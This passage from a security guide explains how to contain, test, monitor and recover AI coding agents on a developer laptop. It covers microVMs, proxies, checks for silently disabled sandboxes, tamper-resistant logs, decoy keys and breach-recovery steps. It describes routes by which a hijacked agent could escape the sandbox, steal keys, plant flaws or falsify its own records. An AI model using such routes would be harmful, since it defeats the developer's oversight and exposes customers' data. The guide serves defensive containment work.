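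Developers acting alone can only add delay as a safeguard against their own impatience. They could keep the policy under a separate administrator account and change it only between sessions. A stricter limit requires someone else to hold the power. For example, a colleague could control the main branch's protection on the Git host, or the cloud account's permissions, so that the developer can't loosen them alone.

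### A new package host on the example laptop

Suppose the web shop is adding a payment service whose library is available only from the payment company's package host. The agent's microVM can reach only the model proxy and the Git proxy, so the agent adds the library to the project's package list, names the host it needs, and stops. The developer has three options. The table assumes the agent works 2,000 hours a year.

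| | Permanent allow | One-hour grant | A person fetches the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the agent can reach the host | 2,000 hours a year | 1 hour | None |
| What a hostile agent could do there | Use anything the host offers, including uploads if it accepts them | The same, until the hour ends | Nothing |
| If someone later tampers with the host | The agent may download the altered library | The agent is safe unless it happens within the hour | The saved copy stays the same |
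| Work for the developer | One decision, then regular reviews | One decision for each grant | Several minutes for each package |

The one-hour grant protects much better than the permanent one against an attack that comes later, but it helps little if the agent is already hostile. At 10 MB per second, the agent can send out a 50 MB repository in 5 seconds.

Fetching the package is the best choice here because a payment library rarely changes. The developer finds the host's name in the payment company's documentation, not in the agent's request, and lets the separate setup microVM reach that host just long enough to download the exact version. Before adding the library to the agent's image, the developer checks that the file's checksum (a short value that changes if the file does) matches the one the company publishes. Deleting the setup microVM also ends the exception, so nobody has to remember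 to withdraw it.

A matching checksum shows that the developer received the published file, but it doesn't show that the file is safe, so the limits on the agent's microVM still have to hold.

If the project needed many packages from this host every week, fetching each one by hand would become tedious, so the developer could add the host to the setup microVM's permanent allowlist. The agent's microVM still wouldn't need access to the host.

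### Deciding before and after the work

Consent is most useful before a session, when the agent isn't waiting for an answer or urging the developer to agree. The developer can then take time to decide which folders, hosts and tokens the task needs and what loss would be acceptable. Anthropic argues that where users can't judge the technical details of an exception, administrators should set an "absolute and always-on" boundary.

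The other good moment is when work leaves the boundary. Before merging the agent's branch, releasing it to the live site or publishing a package, the developer can inspect the finished change and easily reject it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also reserve human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The developer should ask the agent for small branches, which are easier to check.

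## Testing the containment, monitoring it and recovering from a breach

A developer who has set up a boundary, separate identities and limits on files and network traffic still has to test them, because settings files show only what the developer intended. Finding out whether a limit works requires trying to cross it, which is safe with dummy files and harmless requests.

### Checks that leave the model out

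Suppose the developer asks the agent to read the cloud credentials file, and the model replies that it shouldn't. No program tried to open the file, so the exchange didn't test whether the kernel would block access. The reply is evidence of how the model responds to that prompt, but the condition max D(a) ≤ L concerns what happens when a program does try to open the file. A hijacked model or a script in a library could still try later.

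The best way to test the containment is to run a command inside the boundary without involving a model. Codex provides the `codex sandbox` subcommand for this. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools*, explains that the tested command runs exactly as it would during an agent session and fails if the sandbox denies an operation. On macOS, the subcommand can also log each denial, which helps distinguish a denial from an ordinary error. With a microVM, the developer can open a shell in the guest under the agent's account.

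Claude Code's built-in sandbox is harder to test this way, because commands that the developer types at its shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore tells operators to ask Claude to run the test commands and to decline any offer to retry them outside the sandbox. If a saved rule allows a command, however, the retry needs no further approval, so the command can succeed outside the sandbox without any prompt. The developer should read each command's output, not the model's summary of it.

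Each check also needs a comparison. If a request to an unlisted host fails from inside the boundary, the same request should succeed from outside it. Otherwise, the host may simply be down.

| Harmless check | Expected result in the microVM | Expected result in a process sandbox on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Create an empty file in the developer's home folder | No new file appears on the host, even if the guest has a folder of the same name | The write fails |
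| Read a dummy credential placed beside the real ones | The file doesn't exist in the guest | The read fails |
| Contact an unlisted host with the usual proxy settings | The proxy refuses | The proxy refuses, or Claude Code shows a network prompt |
| Contact the same host without the proxy settings | The connection fails because there is no route | The connection or the name lookup fails |
| Repeat these four from a script that starts another script | The same results | The same results |
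| Add a blank line to the agent's settings file | The write fails and the host's copy is unchanged | The write fails |
| Push an empty commit to the main branch | The Git proxy or the Git host refuses | The Git proxy or the Git host refuses |

The credential has to be a dummy because the harness sends command output to the model's provider, so a failed check would leak a real key. The developer should also repeat the file checks with the harness's own reading and editing tools, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover.

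Claude Code's network limit also depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can reach hosts outside the allowlist when the operator has turned off permission prompts, unless `strictAllowlist` or a similar managed setting is on. A check that passes in manual mode could therefore fail in the mode the developer uses for unattended work. The checks should run in the same mode, account and folder as real sessions.

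Passing every check shows that the rules are active and cover the tested actions, but it doesn't prove that the boundary would hold against a determined attacker. A single failure is more informative, because it shows that the agent can take more actions than the developer believed.

### How a sandbox can be off without anyone noticing

A missing boundary rarely causes an error. Builds run and every host and file is accessible, so the developer has less reason to check the settings than when a working sandbox blocks something.

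On Linux, the sandbox may fail to start because bubblewrap or socat (which carries network traffic to the proxy) is missing. Unless `failIfUnavailable` is on, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, and nobody sees the warning in an unattended session.

Cursor has had a similar fallback. In the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, users of its command-line agent describe sessions that continued with an allowlist after the sandbox failed to start. The sandbox still worked in the Cursor editor on the same machines. An update seemed to fix the problem for one user but not for another who installed the same version, so a working sandbox on a colleague's machine is poor evidence that one's own works.

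*The integrity guard*, part of the documentation for a home-made Claude Code sandbox, describes how the sandbox was off for days without any warning. The `claude` command normally started a launcher that ran Claude Code inside bubblewrap. Claude Code's automatic updater then put a new copy in a folder that a new terminal might search first, so the same command could start the unprotected copy.

The repair turned off automatic updates and added a check that blocks every prompt unless it finds a variable that only the launcher sets. The check is in system files that the agent can't edit. It is a good defence against this kind of accident, but the variable shows only that the launcher ran, so the developer still has to test whether the limits work.

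A sandbox can also start normally but fail to enforce a rule. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime before version 0.0.16. If the policy allowed no domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network limit and could leave the network open. The bug has a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10, but it could have been serious for anyone who relied on the network limit to protect keys the agent could read. A test request to an unlisted host could have revealed the bug.

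An update can change a containment limit even when the software works as intended. Claude Code supports mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside the harness, and any process a mod starts runs outside the built-in sandbox. According to Anthropic's release notes, since 9 November 2026 the mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in auto mode and in the mode that skips prompts. This happens even if an administrator has forbidden unsandboxed commands. A setup that passed its checks on 8 November could therefore have had a new way out of the sandbox the next day. On the example laptop, processes started by mods would still be inside the microVM.

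The developer should save the checks as a script on the host, where the agent can't edit it. The script should run after every change to the settings and every update to the harness, the hypervisor, the proxies or the operating system. This is easier if the harness updates only when the developer rebuilds the microVM's image.

### NVIDIA's controls as an acceptance checklist

The checks show whether a limit works, but not whether the developer has chosen the right limits. To judge that, the developer can compare the setup with the controls that NVIDIA's AI Red Team describes as mandatory or recommended for coding agents.

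| Control | NVIDIA's ranking | Does the example laptop meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good locations | Mandatory | Yes. The agent can reach only the model proxy and the Git proxy |
| Block file writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Yes, on the host. The agent can write to temporary folders in the guest, which the developer deletes after each task |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Partly. Existing files are read-only, but the agent could add new ones to its own clone |
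| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Yes, apart from read-only material that the developer shares deliberately |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under its own user where possible | Recommended | Partly. The whole agent is inside, but the developer's editor runs on the host |
| Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Yes |
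| Require fresh approval for each action that would break isolation | Recommended | Yes. Nothing inside the session can grant an exception |
| Inject secrets without sharing them with the agent | Recommended | Yes. The proxies on the host add the keys |
| Limit the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate | Recommended | Yes. The developer rebuilds it for each task |

The gap in configuration files matters most, because NVIDIA ranks that control as mandatory. A new hook or tool configuration in the agent's clone can affect only the current task if it stays in the microVM, but if it reaches the main branch, other developers' harnesses may load it. The Git proxy could prevent this by rejecting any push that adds or changes such a file. The editor is a smaller problem as long as the developer never opens the agent's folder in it.

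NVIDIA's list of nine controls does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. A setup could implement all nine and still give the developer a branch with a hidden flaw. The list also omits monitoring and incident response, although NVIDIA's design for managed company workspaces includes both.

### Keeping records the agent can't alter

The harness can record prompts, tool calls, approvals and results. The proxies can record each attempted connection, including those they block. OpenAI reads its Codex logs alongside alerts from the security software on employees' machines. An AI triage agent uses the logs to investigate alerts and passes its analysis to the security team.

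A triage agent needs containment too, because an attacker can plant text in the logs it reads. Anthropic warns that investigation tools are also open to attack when agents read everything. The triage agent should therefore only be able to read the logs and write a report.

Where session records are stored matters as much as what they contain. By default, OpenAI keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions in the user's home folder. In a microVM, that is the guest's home folder, so a hostile agent may be able to edit the transcripts, and they are lost when the microVM is deleted. The developer should copy records to a collector on the host during the session. The collector should let the agent add records but not read, change or delete old ones, and it shouldn't forward them anywhere the agent chooses.

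An agent that takes over the guest can still send false records or none at all. The proxies' records remain reliable as long as the host is safe. If the Git proxy recorded a push that the harness didn't, the developer should investigate. NVIDIA's managed workspaces similarly collect events inside and outside the virtual machine.

Operators can log traffic from Claude Code's built-in sandbox by replacing its proxy with their own. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code's allowlist doesn't apply to traffic that goes through the replacement. An operator who installs a proxy only for logging could therefore remove the network limit by mistake, unless the new proxy also filters traffic.

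The developer should also test the logging. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added an event to Claude Code's exported logs for each tool call that a rule, a safety check or the sandbox stopped. Six days later, it removed the event. An alert that depended on the event would have stopped firing even if the agent's behaviour had not changed. Every connection refused during the boundary checks should appear in the proxy's log, and a missing entry should count as a failed check.

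### What security software and logs can miss

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops to monitor running programs and alert a security team to suspicious behaviour. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic found that the virtual machine containing Claude also blocked the EDR, which showed the whole virtual machine as a single hypervisor process.

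As its current remedy, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Someone could use a stolen key long before an administrator fetches the log that shows the theft.

NVIDIA instead installs EDR inside the managed workspace's virtual machine. This restores live alerts, but an agent with administrator rights there might be able to turn EDR off. A sudden loss of contact with EDR should therefore also trigger an alert. On the example laptop, alerts from the two host proxies are a simpler substitute. Routine work should produce few refused requests, so the developer should have time to look at each one.

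Live monitoring can miss a theft by a hijacked agent, because the theft can appear in the log as an authorised request. A typical log entry contains the account, the operation, the destination and the result. When the agent steals through a permitted service, all four can match normal work, because the transfer is a theft only by its purpose, which the service cannot record.

Some data thefts can be detected by checking whose API key was used. In the Cowork API case, the key belonged to a stranger, so a proxy that logged a short fingerprint of each key could have revealed the mismatch. There is no mismatch when the agent puts stolen data somewhere that the developer's own account can write to and the thief can read. Anthropic therefore favours inspecting tool results before they reach the model, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

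Decoy credentials are fake keys with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one deserves attention. They can expose a search for secrets that would otherwise look ordinary. The marker that Anthropic's staff added to their Slack thread about the phishing prompt worked the same way.

The web-shop developer could create two cloud keys with no permissions and set the cloud provider to report any attempt to use them. One would go beside the real credentials on the host. Its use would suggest that something had read the developer's home folder. The other would go in the agent's private home folder in the microVM, where hostile code would probably look for keys. The model proxy could also search outgoing prompts for the second key.

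An agent could set off that last alarm innocently by searching too many files, so the alarm is a reason to review the session but doesn't prove an attack. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the session was safe, because hostile code might encode the key before sending it, recognise it as a decoy or never look for it.

### Recovering in the right order

An alert, a failed check or an unexplained push should start the same procedure. The order of its steps matters because some steps destroy what later ones need.

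1. Cut the network from the host. The developer pauses the microVM and stops both proxies, without relying on the agent to cooperate. Any builds that the agent's pushes started have to be cancelled separately, because they run on the Git host. NVIDIA's managed workspaces have a kill switch that stops the virtual machine and ends its login session. On a laptop, pausing is better than shutting down, because it keeps the guest's memory for the investigation.
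2. Preserve the evidence. This means a snapshot of the paused microVM and copies of the host's logs, settings and software versions. Since October 2026, Claude Code's local transcripts have also included each request's system prompt, tools and parameters, according to Anthropic. The developer should keep the evidence away from other agents, because it may contain the instructions that caused the breach.
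3. Revoke the agent's tokens at the services that issued them. Cutting the laptop's connection doesn't stop a thief from using a copied token elsewhere, so if a token may have leaked, this step comes before the copying. The developer's own logins can stay in place unless something on the host was exposed.
4. Discard the microVM, including the clone, the private home folder and the package cache. Cleaning it by hand could leave something behind.
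5. Inspect everything that crossed to the host or the Git server. This includes branches, merged changes, build results and any files that the developer copied out. The review should go back to the agent's first contact with the hostile material, which may be weeks before the alert.
6. Rebuild from an image that predates that contact, fix the cause and issue new tokens. The agent can start work again once the boundary checks pass.

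An operator who used a process sandbox has more to inspect, because the agent worked on the host's own disk. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises reviewing every writable path after an unattended run. On Linux, the review should include anything the session created, because Anthropic's sandbox runtime determines which files to protect when it starts. If the agent later clones a repository, the runtime doesn't protect that repository's hooks, and the developer's own Git could then run them on the host.

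The recovery needed after a breach depends on which boundary failed. If the agent gained administrator rights in the guest but the hypervisor was not compromised, discarding the microVM is enough to remove the agent from the laptop. NVIDIA leaves recovery from a compromised hypervisor to whoever runs the virtualization platform, which on a laptop is the developer. In that case, the developer would have to treat the whole machine as compromised, reinstall the operating system, and use another computer to replace every key and password.

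### The same breach on two laptops

Suppose a tampered library runs while the agent is testing the web shop. It searches for secrets, tries to send them to a server abroad and adds a hidden flaw to the checkout page. On the uncontained laptop, the agent has all the developer's permissions and an open network. The contained laptop has the microVM, the two proxies and the narrow tokens.

| Item | Uncontained laptop | Contained laptop |
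|---|---|---|
| Web-shop repository | The attacker can copy the code and destroy uncommitted work | The library can read the code and alter the agent's clone, but it can't reach the attacker's server |
| SSH key | The developer has to replace it and check every machine that accepts it | It was never in the microVM, so it can stay in use |
| Cloud credentials file | The attacker may have customer records, and the shop may have to notify its customers | It was never in the microVM |
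| Browser profile | The developer has to end open sessions and change saved passwords | It was never in the microVM |
| Git host | The developer has to check every project that their account can change | The developer revokes one token and checks the working branches of one repository |
| Package registry | The attacker may have published a package with the developer's token | The agent had no access, but the developer has to rebuild the library image without the tampered package |
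| Records of the breach | The agent's actions look like the developer's own, and the agent may have deleted local logs | The host has the proxies' records, and the Git host lists the pushes under the agent's name |

Containment helps least with the repository. If the developer merges the altered checkout page before anyone discovers the tampered library, the shop's servers will run the attacker's code with access to live customers, and the loss could exceed L even though every limit on the laptop held. The developer therefore has to review all the work the agent did with that library, including branches merged long before the alert, and replace the live version of the shop if any merged branch contains the attacker's code.
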